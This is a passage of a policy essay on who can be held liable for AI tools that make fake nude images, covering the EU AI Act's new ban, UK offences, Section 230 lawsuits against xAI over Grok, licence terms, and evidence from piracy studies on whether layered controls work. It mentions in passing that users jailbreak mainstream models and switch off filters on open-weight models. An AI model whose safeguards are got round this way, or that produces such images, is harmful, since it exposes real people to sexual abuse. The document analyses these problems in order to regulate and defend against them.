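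### When the offender is a classmate

After 20 girls came forward in the Spanish case of 2023, a youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain doesn't prosecute children under 14, so the court couldn't try the youngest of those involved.

Probation seems a sensible response for teenagers who make these images. A boy who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo may legally have committed the same offence as an adult who collects abuse images, and a long sentence or a place on a sex-offender register could ruin his life. But if adults treat the pictures as a prank, the girls get no protection. Teenagers who act on impulse are also unlikely to know the law, so it can deter them only if they have already learned about it at school.

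Courts also act more slowly than events unfold at a school. The Associated Press reported that in Louisiana in 2025, fake nudes of a 13-year-old girl and her friends spread through their school. Staff couldn't find the pictures, which pupils were sharing on an app that deletes messages. When the girl saw a boy showing one to another pupil on the school bus, she hit him, and the school expelled her. The authorities later charged two boys.

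## Can developers, toolmakers and hosts be held liable?

A schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph has little money and may be too young to prosecute. The business behind the app may have thousands of customers like him. National laws target people who misuse such tools, and since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned some of the tools themselves. The ban clearly covers a business that sells a nudify app, but it is much less clear whether it covers a developer who publishes only weights. A site that hosts other people's models normally becomes liable only after someone tells it what it is hosting.

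### What the EU bans

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

For adults, the ban goes further than the EU's 2024 directive on sharing such images, because it covers nude pictures even if they show no sexual activity. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or edits that don't make an intimate picture more explicit, such as changing the background.

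A program isn't illegal just because it can produce such a picture. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two ways for a provider to break the ban. Under what might be called the purpose test, the provider is liable if the system is intended to make these images. Under a safeguards test, the provider is liable if three things are true together:

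- the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works
- a user can get them without "significant technical modification"
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. An advertising agency that edits swimwear photographs with a badly protected model does not break it, even if the model produces a nude by accident. A studio breaks the ban if it gets around a well-protected model's safeguards to make a nude.

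Private individuals are outside the deployer rules because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. This exemption undercuts the claim in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), an article for a Swedish digital-rights site, that making such a picture on a home computer directly breaches the ban. The article is right that national criminal law can still apply, but where a country doesn't punish making and keeping a fake, the new ban doesn't make it punishable.

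The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, as Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is lower. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, or about 26 days' revenue, which alone might not persuade a profitable site to close.

The table applies the two provider tests to four cases.

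| Case | Who might be the provider | Purpose test | Safeguards test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify app | The business offering it | Breaks it, unless the app reliably checks consent | Breaks it too, unless the app reliably checks consent |
| General open-weight model | The developer, if the release counts as an AI system | Doesn't break it | Depends on the safeguards and the evidence for them |
| Adapter of a real person | The uploader, if an adapter counts as an AI system | Depends on the stated purpose | Unclear, because the sexual content may come from another model |
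| Platform hosting all three | Usually someone else | Rarely applies to the platform | Rarely applies to the platform |

### Nudify apps

The purpose test depends largely on what the provider has published, because the Act defines intended purpose by the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a business advertises that its app undresses women, the advertisement is evidence against it. If the business relabels the app as a swimwear editor, the safeguards test still applies, because the app still produces nudes whenever a customer uploads a photograph.

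A tool for making intimate pictures of real people can be lawful if everyone shown has consented. For example, an adult performer might want one for pictures of herself. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent in such cases. A box for the user to tick would hardly be enough, because a man on Civitai who said that the woman in his pictures was his wife could have ticked it whether or not she had consented.

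The ban covers providers anywhere in the world who offer a system in the EU, but regulators still have to enforce it against them. Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to be down.

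One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had several months' notice and evidently weren't worried. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The sites could therefore obey the ban by blocking EU visitors and still keep about five-sixths of their traffic.

### General open-weight models

Stable Diffusion and Wan have many lawful uses, so their developers' liability depends on the safeguards test, which applies only to an "AI system". The Act defines a system as something that infers from its input how to produce an output. A file of weights can't do this until a program runs it. Recital 97 of the original Act treats models as components that become systems only when something else is added, such as a user interface. On that reading, a developer who publishes only weights hasn't placed an AI system on the market, and the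 ban applies to whoever builds an app with the weights.

Alexandersson also considers it unclear whether sharing weights alone is covered. If it isn't, a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out a short program that somebody else will write within days. Many developers also release that program or run a public demonstration, and either could turn the release into a system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that general-purpose systems can fall under the Act's prohibitions, so having many other uses doesn't exempt a system.

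The European Commission opened draft guidelines on the new ban for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its existing guidelines on prohibited practices are not binding, and it leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, so a developer who follows the guidelines could still lose in court.

If a release counts as a system, a court has to decide what a "significant technical modification" is. Switching off a bundled filter surely isn't one, since it leaves the model unchanged, but training the model on a new set of sexual images probably is. Loading an adapter that someone else has trained is harder to classify, because it takes the user a few seconds but can alter weights throughout the model. Base-model developers are exposed to much more liability if "significant" refers to the user's effort than if it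 refers to the change in the model.

Under Recital 12, an adequate safeguard must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited images. Following common practice is therefore not enough if that practice doesn't work. The provider must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguard that need no significant modification. A removable filter alone therefore looks inadequate, at least for a model that readily makes nudes of real people once the filter is off.

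The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. A company running the model on a server can do all of these. When a user runs it on a home computer, only the safeguards the developer built into the data and the weights remain. Removing sexual images from the training data is easier to defend as adequate than adding a filter, because the user must then train the model further or find a derivative. A court may care less about how long such a safeguard lasts than about whether defeating it counts as a significant modification.

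"Demonstrably" also implies that the developer needs evidence. The technical reports that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed would provide very little. Developers may have unpublished results, but some will have to run tests they skipped.

Those tests may be illegal when they involve child abuse material. The regulation allows for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) where national law accepts a "without right" defence, meaning the person had a lawful reason. It doesn't create that defence in countries that lack it.

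A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, although the developer of an open model can't change the copies that people already have. The legislators allowed for this in recital 12, which makes the duty depend on how the provider released the system and mentions open-source releases. A reasonable response might be to withdraw a faulty version, publish a better one and warn the sites that host copies.

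Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5 or the marking duties in Article 50. An app that undresses people in photos is therefore banned even if its developer gives away the code.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Lejla Eva Podgoršek and Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, argued in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), before the ban passed, that a base-model provider shouldn't be liable when someone else removes its safeguards. They proposed that Article 5 should apply instead to the new system and the person who made it. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that the final rules do this, treating a deliberately modified open model as a new development for which the modifier is liable.

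The legal text reaches a similar conclusion less directly. Whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name is its provider. The original developer isn't responsible for images that a user can get only through significant modification, but may also be liable if the safeguard is trivial to remove.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want to put the blame on the person who removes a safeguard, and to spare the provider if getting round it takes "considerable effort". These proposals conflict when anyone can turn a filter off in a minute, because the person who removes it would be to blame but the provider would not be spared. There is a good argument for holding both responsible, since a developer who knows from four years of experience that users switch the filter off should expect them to do it again.

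### Adapters of real people

An adapter does nothing without a base model, so calling it a system is even harder to justify than calling a full set of weights one. Alexandersson writes that someone who makes an adapter for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that uploading it where people in the EU can download it is illegal. This is in tension with his doubt about whether sharing weights is covered. His conclusion is much better supported when the uploader packages the adapter with a base model and a program to run them.

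If an adapter teaches only an actress's face, its uploader may describe it as a tool for portraits, and the purpose test then does not cover it. It is foreseeable that someone will combine it with a different uploader's model for sexual images, but neither uploader has offered the combination.

A hobbyist may also fall outside the ban because of how the Act defines supply. "Placing on the market" means making a system available for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A company that gives away weights to promote its paid services is acting commercially. The EU's general guide to product law says that occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. The most prolific uploader of real people's likenesses to Civitai was hardly an occasional supplier, but most uploaders would be difficult to call businesses because users tipped so little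 for such models.

The Act also bans "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use and doesn't mention commercial activity. Read literally, this might cover a hobbyist who builds a system at home, even though the Act exempts private users from deployers' duties. Regulators would probably hesitate to read it that way, because the Act clearly leaves private use to national law.

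So the ban is weakest against hobbyists in the middle of the supply chain, who turn a general model into one suited to abuse. An operator who later puts their files into a commercial nudify app is easier to hold liable than the hobbyists are.

### Platforms that host all of them

A model-sharing platform usually isn't the provider of what its users upload. "Placing on the market" means making a system available for the first time, which describes uploading a model better than passing the file on. The Act calls a company that makes someone else's system available a distributor, but Article 5 doesn't list distribution among the banned acts.

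The Act also leaves the EU's existing protection for hosts in place. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it finds out. A sufficiently precise complaint about an illegal app can therefore make Hugging Face liable if it doesn't act quickly. A general report that such apps are common on the site probably can't, so watchdogs who want a platform to act should send it the exact addresses.

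Liability is clearer for hosted apps than for model files. Most of the models that AI Forensics tested would undress a woman on one plain request, and this result is highly reproducible. A company that offers Europeans an app built on one of those models, with no check on its output, probably breaks the ban, whether or not the weights do. If the platform offers an app in its own name, it becomes the provider.

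Other sites only link to AI tools. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put links to nudify tools next to a politician's name, portrait or biography. These pages plainly encourage abuse, but they aren't AI systems, so the researchers want the ban extended to cover them. They also want it to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

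Their headline finding, that one woman member in six is affected, needs care because it includes people whose names appeared on a page without a picture. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were actually online.

Shultz and colleagues also want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check their customers. This duty is well suited to tackling nudify businesses, which need all of these services, and would give regulators somebody to deal with when the operator is anonymous. It would do little to stop adapters being shared for free. Companies that fear a penalty may also drop lawful adult work, as Civitai's dealings with its card processors showed.

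### Who enforces the ban?

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go to court. Germany has made its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible, and the regulator has received more than 40 new posts for all its AI duties, according to Köver. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only about five months before the ban began.

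*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium had picked a likely regulator and set aside money, but its parliament still had to pass the law and hadn't fixed a date for the vote. The ban still applies in these countries, but a victim there may have no authority to call, and going to court alone against an offshore company is expensive.

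An order to block a site may be more useful than a fine that nobody can collect. EU product safety law already lets market authorities ask internet companies to restrict access to a website when the seller won't cooperate and there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk. Determined users can get round a block, but it might deter impulsive teenagers.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission used its separate powers under the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudify apps from spreading. These are sensible places to start, because Commission officials believe app stores are often the main route to the apps, but none of the four is a model-sharing platform.

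The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nvidia counted 18 million Hugging Face users worldwide, but that figure may exclude visitors without accounts, whom the DSA can count. If Hugging Face is below the threshold, a national regulator oversees it under weaker rules.

### Britain's offences and Arkansas's safeguards test

The EU treats nudify tools much like dangerous products, while in the UK making or supplying one is a crime. The UK has separate offences for generators of intimate images and generators of child abuse images. The offence for child abuse image generators, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, also covers possession and carries up to five years in prison.

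Its definition suits open-weight models better than the EU's because it covers anything made or adapted for creating child abuse images, including information in electronic form. A court doesn't have to decide whether an adapter is an AI system. Offenders have trained adapters on pictures of Olivia, a known victim, and possessing such a file can be an offence even if the police can't prove that the suspect used it.

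A general model isn't "made or adapted" for abuse, so this offence doesn't apply to companies such as Stability AI and Alibaba unless they do something far worse than filter poorly. For the same reason, it doesn't cover an ordinary adapter that generates someone's face. The British offences are therefore strong against people who build tools for abuse, but do little to make base-model developers more careful.

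Arkansas's Act 827 is closer to the EU's approach because it uses a "reasonable safeguards" test. Such a test is fairly easy to apply to a company that runs its own image generator, since a jury can ask whether the company blocked obvious requests and compare it with competitors that did. For downloadable weights, the jury would need experts to explain which safeguards were available, how long they would have lasted, and whether any would have stopped the person who made the picture.

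### Section 230 and the American lawsuits

Platforms have a much broader defence in the United States than in the EU. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU's protection for hosts, it generally still applies after someone complains, so a platform that knows about a harmful file and leaves it up can still be immune from a victim's claim under state law.

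A model or adapter uploaded by a user seems to count as information from someone else, so Civitai and Hugging Face would have a strong defence against claims over hosting it. This immunity doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so a platform that knowingly distributed child abuse images couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't cover material that the service helped to create, so a platform that trains an adapter for a user on its own servers, or generates the picture, is in a weaker position than one that only stores a file.

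A company that runs its own image generator has the weakest claim to immunity under Section 230. The user supplies the photograph and the request, but the model generates the naked body. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about a company's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect content that an AI system generates. His remark isn't a ruling, but it fits the statute, which withholds immunity from anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content.

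The lawsuits against xAI over Grok test this idea. In January 2026 a woman whose photographs Grok users had sexualised sued the company in New York, arguing among other things that it had designed an unsafe product. Others have followed, including one filed in August. Claims about design have a better chance of avoiding Section 230 than claims about publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat speed filter that had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the claim concerned the company's own product and not anyone's messages.

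Even a clear win against xAI would do little to show whether Stability AI or Alibaba could be held liable. xAI ran the model, could see the requests and could have refused them, whereas the developer of an open model usually has no contact with the person who made the picture. The victim would be complaining about that developer's own product, so Section 230 may hardly matter, but she would face other difficulties.

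She would first have to show which model made the picture, and the file may contain no sign of it. If she did, the developer would reply that a stranger had altered the model and then committed a crime with it. American courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone substantially changes a product after sale, though less readily if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. The developer might also argue that weights are not a "product", or that publishing them is protected speech. None of these arguments is certain to succeed, but together they make the case slow and expensive.

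Businesses that sell nudify services have fewer excuses. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit relied on laws against unlawful business practices, and the city didn't have to show which base model each site used. Because the city attorney brought the case, no victim had to pay for it or sue in her own name.

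### Why licence terms rarely bind anyone

Some open video models have licences that forbid NCII. If a user breaks this condition, the developer can withdraw the licence and perhaps sue. To do either, it must learn of the breach and identify the user, which it cannot do if the user runs the model offline at home.

Even when the developer could find the user, it has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over harm to somebody else. The woman in the picture has a strong reason to sue, but she normally can't enforce the licence because she isn't a party to it. Several people may also modify a model in turn, and any of them can leave the licence text off the download page, so someone who downloads the last version may never have agreed to the licence. The developer could then rely on copyright instead, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a machine produces them during training.

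Terms are easier to enforce against identifiable account holders than against hobbyists on anonymous image boards. A company may also use them against a victim who has an account. After the woman in New York sued xAI, the company sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring the case there.

Licences do influence companies, as Civitai's response to Stability AI's new terms showed. A licence could also help a developer under the EU ban, because recital 12 lists restrictions on use among possible safeguards. But a licence alone would be poor evidence that the developer had reliably prevented anything.

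### Small developers and open research

AlgorithmWatch warned in April that a badly drafted ban could damage open-source development. Köver summarises the fear that if developers are liable for every possible misuse, research will suffer and the market will go to the few large companies that already dominate it. A large company can keep its model on its own server, monitor its use, and pay lawyers to argue over what counts as "adequate". A university group or three-person start-up that publishes weights can't confine the model to a server or monitor its use, and may not be able to afford the lawyers.

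The final text addresses part of this objection. Recital 12 states that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The Act doesn't apply to systems made solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before release. Researchers can therefore build an image model and study how people might misuse it. Publishing the model openly is riskier, because it may no longer be solely for research. The lower cap on fines for small firms also helps, although it protects small nudify businesses too.

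The remaining uncertainty most affects people who try to comply, since an anonymous modifier can ignore the same rules. A small developer can't tell whether weights are covered, whether loading an adapter is a significant modification, or how much testing is enough. Filtering would also discard a great deal of harmless data if the detector were as prone to false alarms as the one Creţu and colleagues used.

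Alexandersson expects companies to block too much, since the fines are large and a tool can hardly check whether someone has consented. He also suspects that some users will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Both seem likely, but they are stronger objections to making developers liable for every derivative than to asking for basic care before release. A company that trains a video model for millions of people has the resources to filter its data, test how the model responds to further training, and publish the results. Fining the company would punish the wrong party if it had taken these steps and a stranger still spent a week turning the model into something abusive, but not if the model undressed people on request on the day of release.

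## Do the layers add up if determined users can get round each one?

Every control covered so far has a known way round it, and a critic can use this to argue against having any of them. Capable image models are already on many private computers, and nobody can recall those copies. Anyone else needs only one permissive developer or host. On this view, further controls will achieve little and will mostly inconvenience honest people.

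Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Its claims about existing copies are true, though Casper and colleagues point out that ending a service can still make a model much less accessible. But the argument wrongly assumes that one permissive host is enough for everybody. A hobbyist who knows where to look needs only one, while a 14-year-old who has never heard of the host may give up after a couple of failed searches, even though he could have found it.

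The argument is also stronger for images than for video. Older image models can already make realistic nudes, so adding safeguards to a better one changes little. Video models are still improving, so safeguards on the next release could matter, as long as no rival releases an equally good model without them.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that controls work in aggregate, even if some people get past each one. They expect fewer accidental harms, less misuse by unskilled people, less chance that the abuse comes to seem normal, and clearer legal cases against anyone who deliberately removes a safeguard. Hardly anyone has measured these effects for sexual images, so Kamachee and colleagues take their numbers from digital piracy.

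### What the piracy studies found

According to Kamachee and colleagues, removing links to pirated works from search results raises legal sales by 11–14%. They cite a 2023 memo by the economist Michael Smith for the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The text of the memo gives one such figure, "more than 14 percent", from a study of e-books. The 11% seems to be another estimate from the same study. If so, the range was measured only for e-books, not for films or music.

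*Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016) studied publishers that hired companies to find pirated copies of particular titles and get them taken down. It compared the change in sales of those titles with the change for titles without this protection. Most of the gain in sales came from preventing casual copying rather than professional piracy, as the friction argument predicts.

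A 14% rise in sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14%. Suppose a book has 100 buyers and 1,000 people who copy it illegally. Even if all 14 new buyers used to copy it, only 1.4% of the copiers have switched. Sales figures also don't count people who stop copying and buy nothing, and those are the people who matter when the harm is sexual abuse.

Sivan, Smith and Telang (2014), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, observed people's choices more directly. Each participant picked one of 50 films, received a $20 card to spend or keep, and looked for the film with a search engine the researchers had built. Participants were randomly split into three groups. Among those shown ordinary results, 80% got the film legally. The share was 94% when the engine moved legal sites to the top and took pirate sites off the first page, and 56% when it promoted pirate sites instead. In a second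 experiment with 18- to 24-year-olds, promoting legal sites raised the legal share from 62% to 92%. Even people whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy were less likely to take one when legal sites were promoted.

These are large effects, but the participants had money in hand and knew they were in a study. The film industry's trade association also gave money to the research programme, although the researchers say it had no control over the work.

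Removing a single source sometimes achieves nothing. When Britain blocked The Pirate Bay, a large piracy site, users moved to others, according to Smith's memo. Legal viewing rose by 7–12% only after the authorities blocked 19 sites at once in 2013 and another 53 the following year. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) draws the same lesson from its review of the research. The Civitai ban looks more like the Pirate Bay block, since thousands of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face.

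The memo argues for stronger enforcement, and Smith co-wrote several of the studies it summarises, so its selection of findings needs checking. For example, it reports that closing the file-sharing site Megaupload raised box-office revenue by 47% for the top tenth of films. *Internet Piracy and Book Sales* reports that what appears to be the same study found no evidence of a change in box-office revenue. Both can be true if smaller films didn't benefit, but someone who read only the memo would overestimate the benefit of the closure.

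### How far piracy resembles sexual abuse

Piracy and making fake nudes both attract many casual users who take whatever is easiest. The piracy studies are good evidence that small obstacles affect such people, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for fake nudes.

People who can't find a pirated film can rent it, but there is no lawful alternative for someone who wants a nude picture of a particular classmate, so he may search harder. A boy who is only bored, though, can do something else.

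Fear and shame probably make friction work better against abuse than against piracy, since few people expect to lose a job for pirating a song. Even so, Smith's memo reports that a French law under which copyright owners monitored illegal downloading raised music sales on iTunes by 22–25%, though users could hide their connections. If a mild and easily avoided threat raised sales, a real risk of prosecution might well deter some people from making fakes.

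Downloaded models are harder to control than films because a hobbyist who finds a model once can make pictures with it indefinitely, while a film fan has to get past the obstacle again for each new film.

A publisher can also be content with an average improvement, but a control that stops most people doesn't help a woman if it doesn't stop the man targeting her.

### When controls multiply

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a fake nude, and each control stops half of those who meet it. If a person has to get past three controls in turn, and getting past one doesn't make success at the next more likely, the number who succeed is

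1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 125.

If the same skilled 500 people can defeat all three, the second and third controls stop nobody.

This calculation also assumes that everyone has to pass all three controls. Often each control applies to a different route, such as one of three competing apps, and a person needs to get past only one. If each app independently turns away half the users, only 1 in 8 is turned away by all three.

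| Arrangement (invented figures) | People who succeed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One control | 500 |
| Three controls in a row, with independent failures | 125 |
| Three controls in a row, all defeated by the same people | 500 |
| Three alternative apps, with independent refusals | 875 |

Grok is an example of the last arrangement. On 9 January 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers. Journalists cited by Ding and colleagues found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X.

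When controls do come one after another, the result usually falls between 125 and 500 because users differ in skill. The next table uses invented figures for the numbers of people, their chances and the pictures they make. It has no separate row for nudify businesses because their customers are mostly the impulsive users.

| Kind of user | People | Chance of passing each control | People left after three | Pictures before | Pictures after |
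|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive user | 880 | 50% | 110 | 1,760 | 220 |
| Hobbyist | 100 | 90% | 73 | 10,000 | 7,290 |
| Organised offender | 20 | 100% | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 203 | 13,760 | 9,510 |

Together, the controls cut the number of users by 80% but the number of pictures by only 31%, because the people who make the most pictures are the hardest to stop. Each control also lets through a slightly larger share of the people who reach it than the one before, from 55% at the first to 63% at the third, because the easiest people to stop have already gone.

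Counting pictures may understate the benefit to victims, because two pictures of a girl that circulate at her school can do more harm than the 200th picture of an actress. But hobbyists take requests, so some of the 770 impulsive users who were stopped could get a picture from the 73 remaining hobbyists.

### How people choose their tools

Only interviews or records of use can show whether the same people tend to defeat every control. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 adults who make sexual content with AI. They recruited mainly from an online community that prohibits NCII, but three participants said they had made some. Between them, these three had used nudify services, face-swapping, further training of models, and jailbreaks (ways of getting a company's model to ignore its safeguards). They gave sexual gratification,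 boredom, status and money as reasons. People with so many methods will often get past several controls, which is the unfavourable case in the calculation.

Three people can't represent everyone who makes NCII, and the sample as a whole leans towards keen, skilled users. Of the 22 participants who made images, 16 had put together their own set-ups, but seven of those ran them only on remote servers. It is encouraging that even skilled users often depend on a company that could refuse them. Two participants who used AI for sexual role-play in text had run models on their own computers, with no outside rules, but later switched to jailbreaking mainstream models, presumably because those were better or more convenient.

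Friction can also backfire, as some participants became interested only after a chatbot refused a request. One "got very annoyed at the sanitization of ChatGPT" and went looking for a community, where experienced members teach newcomers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) notes that technical forums have become much busier after news coverage of a nudify tool, so a well-publicised ban could have a similar effect. But the same communities can discourage abuse. After one interview, a moderator expanded the group's rules against NCII.

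### The nudify trade

Customers of nudify businesses need little skill, but they do need to find a service. Ding and colleagues cite the Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million.

The download figure is a poor measure of abuse, because people may have downloaded some of the apps for ordinary editing. Revenue averaged about 17 cents a download, so most users probably paid nothing. The publication Indicator separately estimates that the nudify economy is worth more than $36 million.

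Indicator also audited 85 nudify websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. A few companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites at once, much as Britain's larger blocks disrupted piracy. The sites could look for other suppliers, but they would all have to do so at the same time, and some customers would find them offline.

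Controls on open-weight models may have less effect on the businesses that run nudify apps. Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces these apps to the models behind them. If many of the apps run older or closed models, better safeguards on the next open release won't affect them.

### What happened when large sites closed

In February 2018 Reddit banned an early deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers. Ding and colleagues report that many members moved to a dedicated site, which eventually had over 650,000 users. The ban clearly drove members to the new site, but it may not have caused the site's later growth, because the tools became far better and easier to use in those years.

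That site closed in May 2025, after a company permanently withdrew an essential service. Its users lost videos, technical help and a market where people could pay for fakes. Nobody appears to have published figures showing how many of them stopped and how many went elsewhere. Mink and colleagues describe closing such marketplaces as an effective measure, but a closure alone doesn't show how many people gave up trying. Cui and colleagues' study of an image board covers only early 2026, so it can't show whether the board grew after the closure.

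The evidence on nudify services is no better. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that ten nudify websites had shut down. The following month, Indicator published an audit of 85 such sites, which may have included some of the ten. To learn whether use fell, researchers would need visitor numbers for the closed sites and their main rivals from several months before and after the closures. Hosting companies and search engines have some of this data and could share totals without identifying anyone.

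### Compared with what?

Some defenders of open models argue that people should judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what closed models and older tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. If people make 100 abusive images with open models, and would have made 60 of them some other way, the marginal harm is 40 images.

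Before restricting open release, it is right to ask how much abuse would happen without it. For adult NCII, that baseline is well above zero. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 nudify programs built on older, independent face-swapping models, and the Grok episode involved a closed model. There is still little research on abuse through closed models. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on dedicated nudify tools, deepfake communities and risks from the models themselves, and paid less attention to AI built into a social network.

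Open models may still add to the harm that older tools made possible. Many of those tools were open-source themselves, so some wouldn't have existed in a world without open models. They also took more skill to use and produced less convincing pictures. Cui and colleagues found that people who weren't celebrities made up 56% of the targets on the board they studied, and 60% of those in videos. They link the shift towards such targets to falling technical barriers. Adapters trained on a known child victim depend almost entirely on open weights, so nearly all the harm they cause is additional harm from open models.

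Marginal risk also gives odd results when there are two careless suppliers. Suppose 100 people would misuse whichever of two tools was available, one open and one closed. Removing both tools would prevent all 100 cases, but removing only one would prevent none, so each supplier can say that its marginal harm is zero. The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument has the same flaw, because every developer can point to another developer's model. Regulators should therefore also estimate what a control would achieve if it applied to all similar suppliers.

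Kamachee and colleagues favour better safeguards over a ban on releasing open models, as do Casper and colleagues. Neither paper concludes that open models do more harm than good. Mink and colleagues are less sure, and write that it "remains to be seen" whether the benefits of image generators that can depict people will outweigh the harm.

### What the controls cost

Honest users have to get past the controls too. Suppose each of three controls wrongly refuses 5% of lawful users. If the mistakes are independent, the share refused at least once is

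1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

or about 14,000 people in 100,000. A weak extra control may therefore stop few abusers and still turn away thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

Many of those people make lawful sexual content. Mink and colleagues interviewed sex workers who used AI to make more pictures of themselves, a disabled artist who could now work independently, and someone making content about a marginalised sexual orientation. The researchers consider withdrawing services from sites that host NCII models well targeted, and distinguish it from removing all sexual content from a marketplace. Controls inside a model can't easily separate NCII from lawful sexual content.

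Controls can also reduce users' privacy. Six of the 28 participants would only agree to be interviewed by text chat, which suggests how much some of them feared being identified. If controls push such people from home computers to monitored servers, a company will hold a record of their sexual fantasies that could leak.

Research also depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese text model whose release let outsiders study the safety of a system close to the best then available. Much of the work on unlearning, filtering and detecting harmful adapters used versions of Stable Diffusion that researchers could download and alter.

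Kamachee and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers a model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. They accept that this is harder for small developers and academics, who may be unable to afford to run a public service for months.
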